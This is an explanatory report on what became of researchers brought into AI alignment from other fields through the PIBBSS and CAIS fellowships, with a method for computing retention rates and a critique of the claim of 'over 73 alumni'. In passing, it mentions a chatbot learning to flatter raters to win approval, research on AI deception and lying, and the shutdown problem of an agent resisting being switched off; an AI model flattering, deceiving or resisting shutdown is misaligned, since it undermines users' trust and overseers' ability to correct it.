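# What became of researchers recruited into AI alignment from other disciplines

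## The programmes and the people they recruit

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Since 2022 a few organisations have run fellowships that bring physicists, biologists, neuroscientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists into this work for several months. Most fellows had already trained as researchers in another discipline. Records of what they did afterwards are incomplete, and most come from the programmes themselves.

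Alignment research is needed because of how developers build present-day AI. They adjust a very large program step by step, rather than writing out rules of behaviour, until its outputs score well on examples or on some reward. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. A chatbot rewarded for the approval of human raters can learn to flatter as well as to help, because flattery also wins approval. Some alignment researchers look for training methods that narrow the gap between the score and what developers want. Others do interpretability research, studying the inner workings of finished systems to find out what the training put there. Others work on theory, such as what it means for a system to have a goal.

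Capabilities work, by contrast, aims mainly to make AI systems more powerful. The two can look alike from outside. A method that gets a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully serves alignment and also makes the chatbot a better product, so a job title does not always show which kind of work a person does.

AI safety includes alignment, but also evaluation (tests of what a system can do and tends to do) and governance (laws, standards and institutions) when these aim at severe risks from AI. Most alumni figures include everyone working in AI safety. They would therefore count a lawyer who drafts liability rules for AI developers as a success, though she does no alignment research in the strict sense.

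A cross-disciplinary programme is a fellowship that recruits trained researchers from outside machine learning. Its organisers reason that people who study brains, animal groups, markets or legal systems already know a good deal about intelligent behaviour, and that some of this knowledge should apply to AI. PIBBSS, which runs the best documented of these programmes, calls the idea a bet and warns that natural systems and AI systems may differ in misleading ways.

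### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, the organisation's original name. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but it has kept the old name for its fellowship, which has run every summer since 2022.

The basic design has changed little. Fellows arrive with graduate-level research experience in the discipline they trained in (their home field) and spend about three months on one project, with an alignment researcher as mentor. The project is supposed to lie where the home field and alignment overlap. Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised the 2023 round, list examples. One fellow had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, and ran experiments on what groups of language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) might do that a single, more powerful model would not. Another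 applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models. A law professor worked out how strict liability and punitive damages could make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risks.

The first round, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, lasted twelve weeks and paid a stipend of $3,000 a month. Fellows attended a six-week reading group on AI risk beforehand and met at two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. By the rough tally in the PIBBSS retrospective, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. The group was lopsided for a programme with "social systems" in its name, and the organisers thought so too. They had drawn strong applicants from philosophy, physics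 and the brain sciences but had done badly at attracting people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology. The programme still leaned towards natural systems in 2023.

About eleven of the 20 fellows in 2022 worked on broad conceptual questions, such as what makes something an agent or how goals arise in complex systems. PIBBSS remarked that these questions mostly have the same form as ones that philosophers, cognitive scientists and complexity researchers already ask. A fellow from one of those fields could presumably continue the project in their old department. Five others tried to apply ideas from biology, physics or cognitive science to aligning machine-learning systems. That proved harder, and the projects that got going tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning. An evolutionary biologist who wants to continue such a project needs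 skills that their home field may not teach. Of the remaining four fellows, two worked on the ethics of machine learning and two on applied experiments.

Later cohorts were more senior and, at first, smaller. The 2023 round had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and a few fellows worked alone because the organisers trusted them to. Everyone worked remotely for the first half and from a shared office in Prague for the second. According to Nora and Dusan, the average fellow had about three years more research experience than in 2022, and the typical fellow was late in a doctorate or already a postdoc. For 2024, PIBBSS lists 12 fellows, one of them part time, who could use an office in London for the full three months. They were more senior again, and included an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and a biomedical researcher, but also a journalist who was preparing to write about AI safety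 for general readers.

This shift was partly deliberate. After the first summer, the organisers reported that fellows with little research experience had struggled, and that they would be less likely to admit people below graduate level. The 2022 and 2024 alumni were therefore at different points in their careers, so differences between the two groups may not be due to the programme.

The sizes of the next two cohorts are less certain. In its call for 2025, PIBBSS said that it had supported around 50 researchers, which agrees with the sum of the first three cohorts. In a second notice, it offered up to six places in a track on cooperation among AI systems but gave no total for the cohort. The track was open to people of any background, though the organisers expected it to best suit those from fields such as game theory, political science and anthropology. In mid-2026 PIBBSS (2026) counted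 "over 73 alumni". Subtracting 50 leaves about 23 people for the 2025 cohort, but only if the 73 includes only fellows and excludes the summer 2026 cohort, which was still at work in London when the count appeared. In the same announcement, PIBBSS opened its first winter round, for about 20 fellows in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and added linguistics, media studies and the humanities at large to its list of fields.

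These cohorts are so small that one fellow accounts for 5 percentage points in a group of 20 and more than 8 in a group of 12.

Fellows receive enough to live on for a summer. The stipend was still $3,000 a month in 2025, with a $1,000 housing allowance for those who had to move. It rose to $4,000 plus housing support for summer 2026, while the Cape Town fellows get $3,000 with accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. In a fundraising appeal, PIBBSS put the cost of one extra fellow at roughly $30,000 for three months, though it said this could be an overestimate. Much of the cost beyond the stipend is for research management, engineering help and expenses.

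Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has paid for part of this. An early grant for the fellowship from Open Philanthropy came to $239,000. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three more, of April 2025, that together come to $1,686,290. (Good Ventures is the foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.)

### The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship

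The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, ran a fellowship in 2023 for philosophers only. Its reasoning was narrower than that of PIBBSS. CAIS argued that AI safety was a young field with much of its conceptual groundwork still undone, and that philosophers have practice with imprecise concepts. Fellows were to find unclear concepts in the AI safety literature, analyse them philosophically, and publish the results for technical researchers and decision-makers to use.

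PIBBSS pairs most of its fellows with a mentor, while CAIS emphasised guest speakers. These included the well-known philosophers Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan, and machine-learning researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The fellows' papers and drafts appeared between February and October 2023, and several had two or more fellows as authors. Their subjects included deception by AI systems and the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable agent that does not try to prevent people from switching it off. About ten philosophers appear as authors in the fellowship's news list, which gives a rough idea of the cohort's size but is not a list of fellows.

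Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS for the fellowship. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (whether AI systems hold up against inputs designed to make them fail) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. Dividing the full grant by the number of fellows therefore overstates the cost per fellow, by an amount that can't be worked out from the grant's description.

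CAIS also wanted to encourage conceptual research on AI safety among academic philosophers beyond its own fellows. Its fellows organised workshops, received $50,000 to run one connecting technical and conceptual researchers, and helped bring about a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. A fellow who returned to a philosophy department and kept writing about AI was doing what the programme had hoped for, though a programme that counted only jobs at alignment organisations might see that person as a loss. PIBBSS had a looser aim, to connect alignment with other fields that had relevant knowledge and talent.

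### Programmes open to all backgrounds

Three general programmes that have published figures on their alumni serve as points of comparison. MATS is a large research fellowship whose fellows work in streams under particular mentors. One mentor leads the science of evaluation team at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems. AI Safety Camp puts volunteers into small teams that work part time, mostly online, on a project proposed by a more experienced researcher. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings on AI safety with a facilitator.

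All three take people from any discipline, so their figures mix computer scientists with people who have left another field. A course of readings is also a much smaller commitment than three months of full-time research. MATS is the most similar in form to the PIBBSS fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes both as programmes for people starting a research career, whereas PIBBSS, after its 2024 round, wrote of attracting "senior academic talent". Both descriptions can be fair, since a postdoc is senior to a recent graduate but junior to a professor, and how a programme describes its alumni may depend on whom it compares them with.

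### The last day

Since 2023 the PIBBSS fellowship has ended with a symposium at which fellows present their projects. By then they have about three months' work to show, such as a draft, some experiments or perhaps a proof. In the first year many had not made even a draft public, because their writing lagged behind their research. Fellows usually also have a mentor who knows their work and new acquaintances in the field. Their stipend stops when the fellowship ends, and the fellowship does not include a job afterwards.

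Most fellows have a position to return to. A doctoral student has a thesis to finish. A postdoc has a contract to complete, usually in the home field, and the next application will probably go to people who judge publications in that field. During the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS noticed that academic and professional obligations cut into the time some fellows gave to their projects and could affect their choice of topic. Fellows also tended to aim for academic papers, while the organisers would have liked quicker posts on the online forums where much of the alignment discussion takes place. PIBBSS resolved to be more careful about admitting people with such conflicts. To the extent that it did so, later cohorts will contain fewer fellows with a strong reason to return to their home field, and more of them should stay in alignment for that reason alone.

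The organisation offers a few follow-on places of its own. In January 2024 it began to host affiliates, researchers whom it supports for longer than a summer, and about a year later it had three technical researchers in six-month programmes. It estimates that an affiliate costs about $50,000 for six months. In the winter of 2025–26 PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in the mathematics of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. These posts suit mathematicians and physicists far better than lawyers or biologists. After the 2024 round, PIBBSS said it needed to provide more structured support after the fellowship. It had also dropped the closing retreat that year to save money, and found that it had underrated the value of a clean ending.

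Fellows then go in several directions. Some continue alignment research at a research organisation, on their own grant, or through another fellowship. Some return to their home field and stop working on AI. Others join AI companies, in safety or capabilities work, or move into government or policy. Some alumni act as bridges, working in their home field while continuing to exchange people, problems or results with alignment research.

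In its call for applicants to the winter round, PIBBSS lists Anthropic, Google, the AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among the places where past fellows have found positions. Organisations choose such examples to attract applicants, so they show that these routes exist but not how many people took each. The routes also overlap. An assistant professor who keeps her post and starts to supervise doctoral students in AI safety has both returned to her home field and stayed in AI safety, so a programme's percentages depend on how it classifies her.

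## Deciding who counts as an alumnus and what counts as staying

A retention rate depends on who is counted, when their careers are checked, and which kinds of work count as staying. Reasonable people would make these choices differently, so the same set of careers can yield a rate of 20% or one above 80%.

### The group

The widest definition of an alumnus covers everyone the programme admitted. The admissions list exists before the first day, so nobody can trim it later to improve the result. It includes a fellow who leaves in the third week because the work doesn't suit her, and it should if the question is what a programme gets for the places it offers. It seems fair to leave out people who accepted a place and never came, provided the programme states how many there were.

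Counting only the fellows who finished suits someone who wants to know what three full months do to a career. But the people who finish are, on the whole, the ones who liked the work, so excluding the others raises the retention rate. It can also be unclear who finished. In the list of 2023 projects that Nora and Dusan (2024) published, one fellow's entry reads "no written work submitted", though she may well have attended until the last day. PIBBSS lists a part-time fellow for 2024, who could have done everything the organisers asked and still have spent much less time on alignment than the rest.

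The easiest alumni to count are those a programme can find, and it can end up counting only them without deciding to. Alumni who stay in alignment are easier to find because they keep meeting the organisers. In October 2023, for instance, PIBBSS helped to run a workshop on agent foundations (the theory of what makes something an agent), and several alumni were invited. A neuroscientist who has gone back to the laboratory hears from the organisers less often and has less reason to reply.

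The word "alumni" can also cover more than one programme. PIBBSS's fundraising appeal cites Simplex, a research organisation, as an example of what its alumni have founded, but the founder came through the affiliate programme, not the summer fellowship. Other people have done both. Guillaume Corlouer was a fellow in 2023 and an affiliate in 2024, so adding the two programmes' totals counts him twice.

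For most purposes, the best denominator is everyone who started, counting each person once, with the number who finished and the number who could not be traced reported alongside it.

### The date

A few months after a fellowship ends, alumni still answer emails and the organisers can use the result of a follow-up in their next funding application. But many fellows' positions at that point depend on a contract that hasn't ended. One may be finishing a doctoral thesis, while another counts as staying because PIBBSS is still paying him for a six-month affiliateship. After three years most such arrangements have run out, so a person's position is better evidence of what they wanted, or at least of what they could get. By then, though, more alumni have lost contact, and a figure can be calculated only for older cohorts. PIBBSS's retrospective on the 2022 round, written before the 2023 round began,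 reported no sign that fellows from distant disciplines were less likely to commit to alignment in the long run, but called it "largely too early to tell".

Because people leave and come back, it is better to check on alumni at two dates than at one. A student who has gone back to finish a thesis seems to have left the field at six months, but may be an alignment researcher three years later. For the PIBBSS fellowship, one year and three years would be sensible, because a six-month follow-on place will have ended by the first date and most fellows who were late in a doctorate will have finished it by the second.

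The interval also has to be the same for every cohort. Recording where all alumni are today is simpler, but in October 2026 that measures the 2022 fellows four years after the programme and the 2025 fellows one year after, and an average of the two describes neither cohort. The phrase "have gone on to" is worse because it gives no date. Someone who spent half a year at an AI safety organisation and then returned to ecology still counts as having gone on to a role in AI safety, so a total built that way never falls when people leave the field.

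### The work

A funder who wants more alignment researchers will count only people who do alignment research as having stayed. This is the clearest definition, but it excludes a law professor who works on liability for AI developers and whom PIBBSS considers one of its successes. It also requires deciding how to classify projects that could be either alignment or capabilities work.

Counting all of AI safety includes the law professor and matches most published figures, but makes the boundary vaguer. A dataset of 600 alumni, described in a later section, uses no formal definition of AI safety work.

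The loosest definition of staying counts any work that draws on the programme. This suits the aims of the CAIS fellowship, which hoped that philosophers would remain philosophers and think about AI. But almost anyone who has spent a summer on a subject can truthfully say it influenced them, and nobody else can check.

Most definitions of staying also need a minimum share of working time spent on alignment. Nora and Dusan report that the 2023 fellows went on, among other things, to publish work relevant to AI risk, teach university courses on AI safety, join AI safety organisations, and become PIBBSS affiliates. An affiliate works on the subject full time, while a lecturer who teaches one course a year might give it a tenth of her time. A count that treats the two alike will overstate retention.

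### A scheme of destinations

It is easier to record where each person went first and then decide which destinations count as staying. The eight destinations below should be enough. The right-hand column shows where an invented cohort of 20 fellows, all of whom started the programme, were one year after it ended.

| Destination | Who belongs there | Invented cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | People whose main work is alignment research, at any employer or on a grant | 4 |
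| Other AI safety work | People who mainly do evaluation or governance research, or run programmes that support AI safety research | 2 |
| Policy | People who mainly make or advise on AI policy, in government or close to it | 1 |
| Capabilities work | People who mainly make AI systems more powerful | 1 |
| Home field with continuing alignment work | People with a main post in their old discipline who also have recent alignment or other AI safety work to show, such as a paper or a supervised student | 4 |
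| Home field without it | People in their old discipline with nothing of that kind from the past year | 4 |
| Something else | People in any other job, or in none | 1 |
| Not traced | People about whom nobody has reliable, recent information | 3 |

A person who fits two rows is counted under the work that takes up most of their time in the month of the count, whatever their job title or employer. An engineer who trains more powerful models at a company with a large safety team therefore belongs under capabilities work. If two kinds of work take equal time, or nobody knows the split, the person goes in the row less flattering to the programme, because the programme usually does the counting. A note records the other activity. These rules aren't needed for a professor who teaches biology and runs a small alignment project, because the fifth row is for people who work between two fields. In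 that row, the note should show whether the continuing work is alignment research or another kind of AI safety work.

Two fellows from PIBBSS's 2024 cohort show how these definitions apply. One was an assistant professor of mathematics who planned to keep collaborating with interpretability researchers, and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. While these are only plans, he belongs under "home field without it". He moves up a row once he has a joint paper or a student. The other, a journalist, is harder to classify. If he returns to journalism and writes about AI safety, he is doing what the fellowship prepared him for, but he also belongs under "home field without it", because reporting on the field is not alignment, evaluation or governance work. PIBBSS might fairly object, and a note beside his entry would answer the objection better than loosening the definition for everybody.

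Fellows from computer science raise a different problem, because ordinary machine-learning research can count as both their home field and capabilities work. Their research has to be classified by its purpose.

### From destinations to a rate

Retention is a fraction:

R = S ÷ N

N is the number of people in the chosen group, and S is the number known to be doing the chosen kind of work on the chosen date. The retention rate, R, is S ÷ N, and the attrition rate is 1 − R only if everyone has been traced. If U people are untraced, some of them may have stayed, so true retention lies between S ÷ N and (S + U) ÷ N.

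For the invented cohort, N is 20 if everyone who started counts and 17 if only traced alumni do. The capabilities researcher and two of the four people in the "home field without it" row say that the fellowship still influences their work. All eight people in the two home-field rows work at universities.

| What counts as staying | People | Share of all 20 | Share of the 17 traced |
|---|---|---|---|
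| Alignment research as main work | 4 | 20% | 24% |
| Any AI safety work as main work, including policy | 7 | 35% | 41% |
| The same, plus home field with continuing alignment work | 11 | 55% | 65% |
| Any work that draws on the programme | 14 | 70% | 82% |
| Any role in government, AI safety, academia or independent research | 15 | 75% | 88% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same careers. Most of the difference between 20% and 88% comes from how the work is defined. Dropping the three untraced people adds 4 to 13 percentage points, with the largest gains where the definition is loosest. The policy adviser is in the second row because her job concerns severe risks from AI. If she worked on copyright in AI training data, the count there would be six.

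The three untraced people also make the retention rate uncertain. By the definition in the third row, it is 55% if all three have left and 70% if all have stayed. The 65% rate among traced alumni is right for the whole group only if the missing three stayed at about the same rate, and people who have lost touch probably did not.

Two years later, two fellows who had gone home to finish their doctorates have taken posts in alignment research, and one alignment researcher has lost her grant and become a software developer outside AI. Five people now do alignment research, or 25%. A programme that counts everyone who has done it at any point since the fellowship would report six, or 30%. The number doing alignment research has risen by only one since the first count, although three people moved.

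### "Over 73 alumni"

In its 2026 call for the Cape Town round, PIBBSS wrote that "over 73 alumni" had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. Whether this is a record of 73 successful placements, as an applicant or donor could easily assume, depends on how many alumni there were in total.

PrincInt's total of 73 alumni probably excludes the summer 2026 fellows, who can't have gone on to anything yet. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows, and a 2025 cohort of about 20, the size PIBBSS gives for its cohorts, would bring the total to roughly 70. A copy of the organisation's home page, apparently from early 2026, months before the summer cohort began, also gives the total as 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". This is weak evidence, because the copy is on an unrelated website.

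That makes 73 alumni in such roles out of some 70 fellows. An honest count of outcomes almost never reaches 100%. For this one to be right, nobody in four years could have lost touch with the organisers, left research for an ordinary company or stopped work for a while, and the journalist would have to count as an independent researcher. It is much more likely that 73 is the number of people who have been through the programme, and that the rest of the sentence lists places where some of them now work. Someone drafting a recruitment notice could write that without meaning to mislead anyone.

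The total may also include people from outside the fellowship. PrincInt's home page describes an affiliate programme and a six-week mathematics residency too, and doesn't tie the 73 to any of the three. Including six affiliates would hardly change the comparison. Including the residency might change it if many people have taken part, because the 73 could then be a minority of a much larger group. The claim would then be somewhat informative, but nobody outside the organisation could work out the rate.

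Even if all 73 do hold such a role, that doesn't show they all stayed in alignment, because the list of roles includes academia, where most fellows came from. A doctoral student or postdoc already fitted the description when they applied, and would still fit it if they went straight back to their old department and never thought about AI again. This is how the bottom row of the table above reaches 88% while including four people who do no alignment or other AI safety work.

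A university post doesn't mean an alumnus has left the field. PrincInt's home page has testimonials from six alumni, and at least three of them work at universities: an assistant professor of philosophy, an assistant professor of law, and a postdoc at Oxford who moved from computer science into AI safety research. All three connect their work with AI safety. PrincInt presumably chose them for that reason, so we can't generalize from them to the other 67.

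An older version of the claim was more informative. In 2024 Nora and Dusan wrote that alumni had joined various AI organisations or taken academic positions "pursuing relevant AI safety research". With that condition, an academic post means that the person stayed. PrincInt's call for its summer 2026 cohort lists "academia" without the condition, as does the Cape Town call that gives the figure of 73.

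The other three labels are also vague. Staff of the AI Security Institute fit two of them, government and AI safety labs. "Independent research" could describe an alignment researcher with a two-year grant or a postdoc between contracts. "AI safety labs" may or may not include Anthropic, where not every job is in safety. PIBBSS was more exact in its earlier fundraising appeal, where it wrote that alumni worked on the safety teams of Anthropic and OpenAI.

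To calculate a retention rate for the fellowship, a researcher would therefore need to ask PrincInt for the names of the 73 people, the programme each attended, and each person's main work one year after it ended, with the date and source of that information. Much of this can be done without PrincInt's help. PIBBSS has published the names of its 2022, 2023 and 2024 fellows, so N is 50 for those three rounds, and a patient researcher could assign each fellow to a row of the scheme.

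## What the PIBBSS fellowship has reported about its alumni

PIBBSS published a retrospective on each of its first three rounds. The organisers wrote each one within months of the round ending, and most of the text describes the summer's retreats, mentoring and projects. Only a few sentences in each are about what the fellows did next.

| Round | Fellows | When the organisers wrote | What they went by | Fuller version |
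|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Within nine months of the end | Their own estimates and a survey of mentors | Offered to evaluators on request |
| 2023 | 18 | Internal report in the final month, public version in the first half of 2024 | Their own impressions, with surveys of fellows and mentors | The internal report, which is not public |
| 2024 | 12 | About three months after the end | Selected cases and ratings by mentors | Offered to funders |

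### The 2022 round

Only the first retrospective includes numbers for the fellowship's effect on its fellows. PIBBSS estimated that at least 6–10 of the 20 (30–50%) had made interesting progress on a promising line of research, and that at least 11–15 (55–75%) had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. It also believed that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 (60%), meaning they would have thought or worked differently without it.

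The organisers based these numbers on their own judgement. They knew the fellows well from weekly check-ins and two retreats, but still left a margin of several people on two of the three estimates. The wording "at least 11–15" is also unclear, because it gives a range as a minimum. They did not say what a fellow had to do to count, so nobody else could repeat the exercise.

None of the three figures is a retention rate. A fellow who attended the reading group and both retreats, and then decided that worries about AI were exaggerated, would still count as having had significant exposure. The organisers said only that they expected some of the 11–15 to continue engaging with the field. Their reason for the figure of 12 was that many had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand, which doesn't show what those fellows did afterwards. The organisers added that some fellows had changed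 their research direction or career, some had taken jobs, and some had begun helping to bring other people into alignment, but the retrospective gives no number for any of these groups.

The estimate of research progress was also hard to check from outside, because PIBBSS did not publish a list of what the fellows had produced. When a reader asked about this in the comments, the organisers said that some teams were still working, some had submitted manuscripts to journals, some had concerns about releasing hazardous information, and other projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. These explanations are reasonable, and at least one project with nothing public at the time of the retrospective was published later. According to PIBBSS's fundraising appeal, work that began in 2022 on whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) can model how learning changes over a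 lifetime became a paper at CogSci, a cognitive science conference, in 2024.

Only the mentors' survey came from people other than the organisers. Of the 10 mentors who answered, out of 14, eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it had been better. They valued new perspectives on their own research, new collaborators and joint results. The survey is therefore evidence more about the mentors' summer than about the fellows' careers. The organisers' estimate that the round had produced three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors is a better clue to the fellows' careers, since a fellow who still works with an alignment researcher is still in contact with the field. But those collaborations would account for only a minority of the 20 fellows.

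PIBBSS thought it was too early to dismiss doubts about whether fellows from distant disciplines would commit to alignment. The 2022 cohort could not have settled the question however much time passed. The doubts are about how such fellows compare with others, presumably people who come to alignment from computer science, and by the organisers' tally none of the 20 fellows came from that field. Comparing the disciplines with one another would not help much either, since none had more than about five fellows.

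Individual cases at least show that people from distant fields sometimes commit to alignment. Jan Kirchner moved into alignment from neuroscience and credits the programme with giving him the environment he needed to do it. A copy of PrincInt's home page lists him as a researcher at Anthropic. He was almost certainly a 2022 fellow, because his name isn't on the lists for 2023 or 2024 and he was already a mentor in 2023. That summer he supervised a fellow, Nischal Mainali, on a project that used neuroscience.

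### The 2023 round

Nora and Dusan (2024) wrote that the "degree of lasting commitment" to AI risk work among the 2023 fellows had been a pleasant surprise. They also believed the programme had done better than in 2022 at causing people to move into AI risk research.

"Lasting" is a strong word given how little time had passed. The public retrospective drew on an internal report from September 2023, the month the fellowship ended, and came out before the 2024 round began. The organisers could have known at most what fellows were doing about nine months after it ended, when many may still have had a doctorate or a postdoctoral contract to finish.

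The organisers say they did better than in 2022 but give no number for either year. If they were comparing against the 12 fellows out of 20 from the first retrospective, doing better would mean at least 11 of the 18. But the fellowship can affect someone's thinking without causing them to change fields, so the 12 may not be the right baseline. The organisers may simply have been comparing their impressions of the two groups.

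Besides fellows who published or taught, Nora and Dusan mentioned some who had joined Astra (another AI safety programme), Apart or the Transformative Futures Institute (both AI safety organisations), or who had become PIBBSS affiliates. They did not say how many fellows went to each, so it could be one person or four in each case. Astra and the affiliateship are also temporary by design.

A few of the 18 can be traced a little further. Guillaume Corlouer, who spent the summer on the mathematics of how neural networks learn, became an affiliate and co-wrote a study of lying in language models, which a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted in 2024. Eleni Angelou worked on how to study the behaviour of language models and on the philosophy of science. More than two years later, the copy of PrincInt's home page listed her as a winter 2026 fellow at the Centre for the Governance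 of AI, an AI policy research organisation. She was still in AI safety, but apparently in governance and again in a fellowship.

Nora and Dusan were pleased that the later fellows had about three more years of research experience, but this makes the two rounds harder to compare. The programme had also changed to include a stay in Prague, a symposium that drew about 170 visitors, and three reports that each fellow wrote during the summer, including a plan and an account of how the project might fail. Any better results could have come from the fellows' greater experience, any of these changes, or chance, and no analysis could separate these explanations with 20 people in one round and 18 in the other.

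At the end of the round the organisers also surveyed fellows and mentors and printed some of the replies anonymously. One fellow felt more confident about working in alignment after having an experiment to run and a research community to belong to. Another counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators and some 30 people they could now ask research questions. A third had learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over neatly to interpretability, and that some may be useless there, but still thought one family of them promising. The replies show some of what a summer can do for someone, but the organisers chose which ones to print and did not say how many people had answered. The survey was also taken in the last days of the fellowship, so it could record people's plans but not what they went on to do.

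Nora Ammann, one of the two organisers, gave a less favourable assessment of the research after she stepped down as leader in 2024. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by Ryan Kidd of MATS, she wrote that after the first two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She thought that too many theoretical projects had lacked contact with experiments, and that about 10–15% of each cohort should be people or projects from experimental machine learning. In the retrospective, she and Nešić had been considerably more excited about the output of 2023 than about that of 2022. The two assessments are compatible, but together they suggest that the 2022 output had set a low bar.

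### The 2024 round

The third retrospective seems to date from about December 2024, three months after the round ended, judging by its place in the list of posts on the AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page. This time PIBBSS described six of the 12 fellows individually and presented three of them as having made a transition.

Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, which break down the internal activity of a language model into thousands of separate features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a place name or a tone of voice. Clarke found that features do not switch on independently of one another, and that a small number of combinations turn up far more often than the rest. Interpreting features one at a time could therefore miss what a group of them represents together. He had posted about this on the Alignment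 Forum by about the time of the retrospective, so he had published in his new field within months. PIBBSS judged that his move had "high counterfactual value", but did not mention an employer or a grant.

Agustín Martinez Suñé had a doctorate in computer science. His project combined language models with automated planning to give measurable guarantees about what an AI agent will do. Automated planning is an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that provably reaches a goal. PIBBSS wrote in the main text that the fellowship had led directly to a postdoctoral offer from a world-class university, but described the offer as "informal" in the appendix. The later copy of PrincInt's home page lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford and quotes him as saying that the fellowship played a key role in his move into AI safety. He had also started work on a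 scholarship programme in AI safety for Argentina.

His case is the best documented of the three, but it does little to resolve the old doubt about distant fields, since computer science is the field closest to alignment. The third person PIBBSS presented as having made the transition, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, kept his professorship.

PIBBSS described the work of another of the six, Aron Vallinder, as solid progress in line with what he was already doing. His project was on how cooperation might evolve among language models. The fellowship therefore probably did not change his direction, though he may well have stayed in AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supported the project, described it again in July 2025 but did not mention where he was working by then.

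PIBBSS reported only that several of the remaining fellows had secured a way to continue their research at universities or research organisations, without saying how many. The retention formula from the previous section therefore gives a wide range for 2024. This report assumes that retention means having alignment research as one's main work, and that Clarke and Martinez Suñé meet that definition but Liokumovich and Shaun Raviv, the journalist in the cohort, do not. With the other eight fellows untraced, the retention rate is between 2 in 12 (17%) and 10 in 12 (83%).

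Mentors again gave favourable ratings. Six out of eight rated their project's outcome at least seven out of ten, and eight out of nine thought they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. One gave moderate praise, calling a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. The questions differed from those asked in 2022, so the answers don't show a trend, and none covered what fellows did after September.

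### Adam Shai and Simplex

PIBBSS's most frequently mentioned success came from its affiliate programme. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech, had spent over a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. As an affiliate, he applied computational mechanics, a theory of prediction developed in physics, to language models.

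Suppose a machine switches between hidden settings, and an observer sees only its output. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each setting and update these probabilities after each new output. Each set of probabilities is called a belief state. If we plot the belief states that an ideal observer can reach, the points form a definite shape that we can calculate in advance. A network that has learned to predict the machine's output well may have the same shape somewhere in its internal activity, so interpretability researchers can look for it there.

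Shai and his co-authors reported their result in 2024 under the title *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Transformers are the kind of network behind current chatbots, and the residual stream is the running record that each layer reads and adds to. When PIBBSS wrote its fundraising appeal, this was the most upvoted research post of the year on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. Votes measure interest, not correctness, but they show that a neuroscientist had got the attention of alignment researchers within months.

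Senior people from theoretical fields often lack experience in machine-learning engineering, so PIBBSS pairs them with someone who has it. It paired Shai with Lucas Teixeira, its research lead, who had been an engineer at the AI company Conjecture and had helped run Conjecture's Refine, a programme that PIBBSS considered similar to its own in some respects. According to PIBBSS, the pairing significantly improved the quality and pace of Shai's experiments. Ammann also thought the case was a good example of what the organisation should be doing, which is to help ambitious early-stage ideas develop until they can win support elsewhere. But she added that Shai's ideas had already been relatively mature. He might have reached the same point without PIBBSS, perhaps more slowly.

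Shai then founded Simplex, a research organisation that pursues computational mechanics as an approach to AI safety. PIBBSS lists Simplex among the places where its alumni have found work, and Shai was also due to supervise researchers at MATS. Counting only the recruits who stayed in the field would miss the openings he has created for others.

After its first round, PIBBSS suspected that much of its value might come from a few exceptional cases. If so, Simplex could matter more than whether nine or eleven fellows in a given cohort stayed in the field, and a programme that tried to maximise retention might turn away the unusual people who produce such cases. I think this is a fair objection to judging PIBBSS by its retention rate alone. But a funder betting on exceptional cases still needs to know how many places PIBBSS filled for each one, and in which programme.

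The organisers told Kidd that affiliates need a proven record of excellent research, and that they fill the few affiliate positions largely through personal recommendations. The fellowship takes more risks. A committee reads the applications, and mentors have the final say. An affiliate's later success is weaker evidence of what the support achieved than a fellow's, because PIBBSS chose affiliates who had already succeeded. Fernando Rosas, another affiliate, had more than 125 journal articles and posts at three British universities when PIBBSS described him as someone it was helping into the field.

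PIBBSS (2026) wrote in its call for the Cape Town round that past fellows had started their own safety organisations, but did not name any. The organisers have publicised individual affiliates' work, such as Shai's, but do not appear to have published a list of where affiliates went when their support ended.

### Since the 2024 retrospective

PrincInt does not seem to have published a retrospective on the 2025 round, although its fellows finished about a year ago and each earlier retrospective came out within nine months. The summer 2026 fellows finished only last month, so there can be little to report about them yet. No count of alumni by destination seems to have been published for any round. The closest figure is still the total of 73 alumni.

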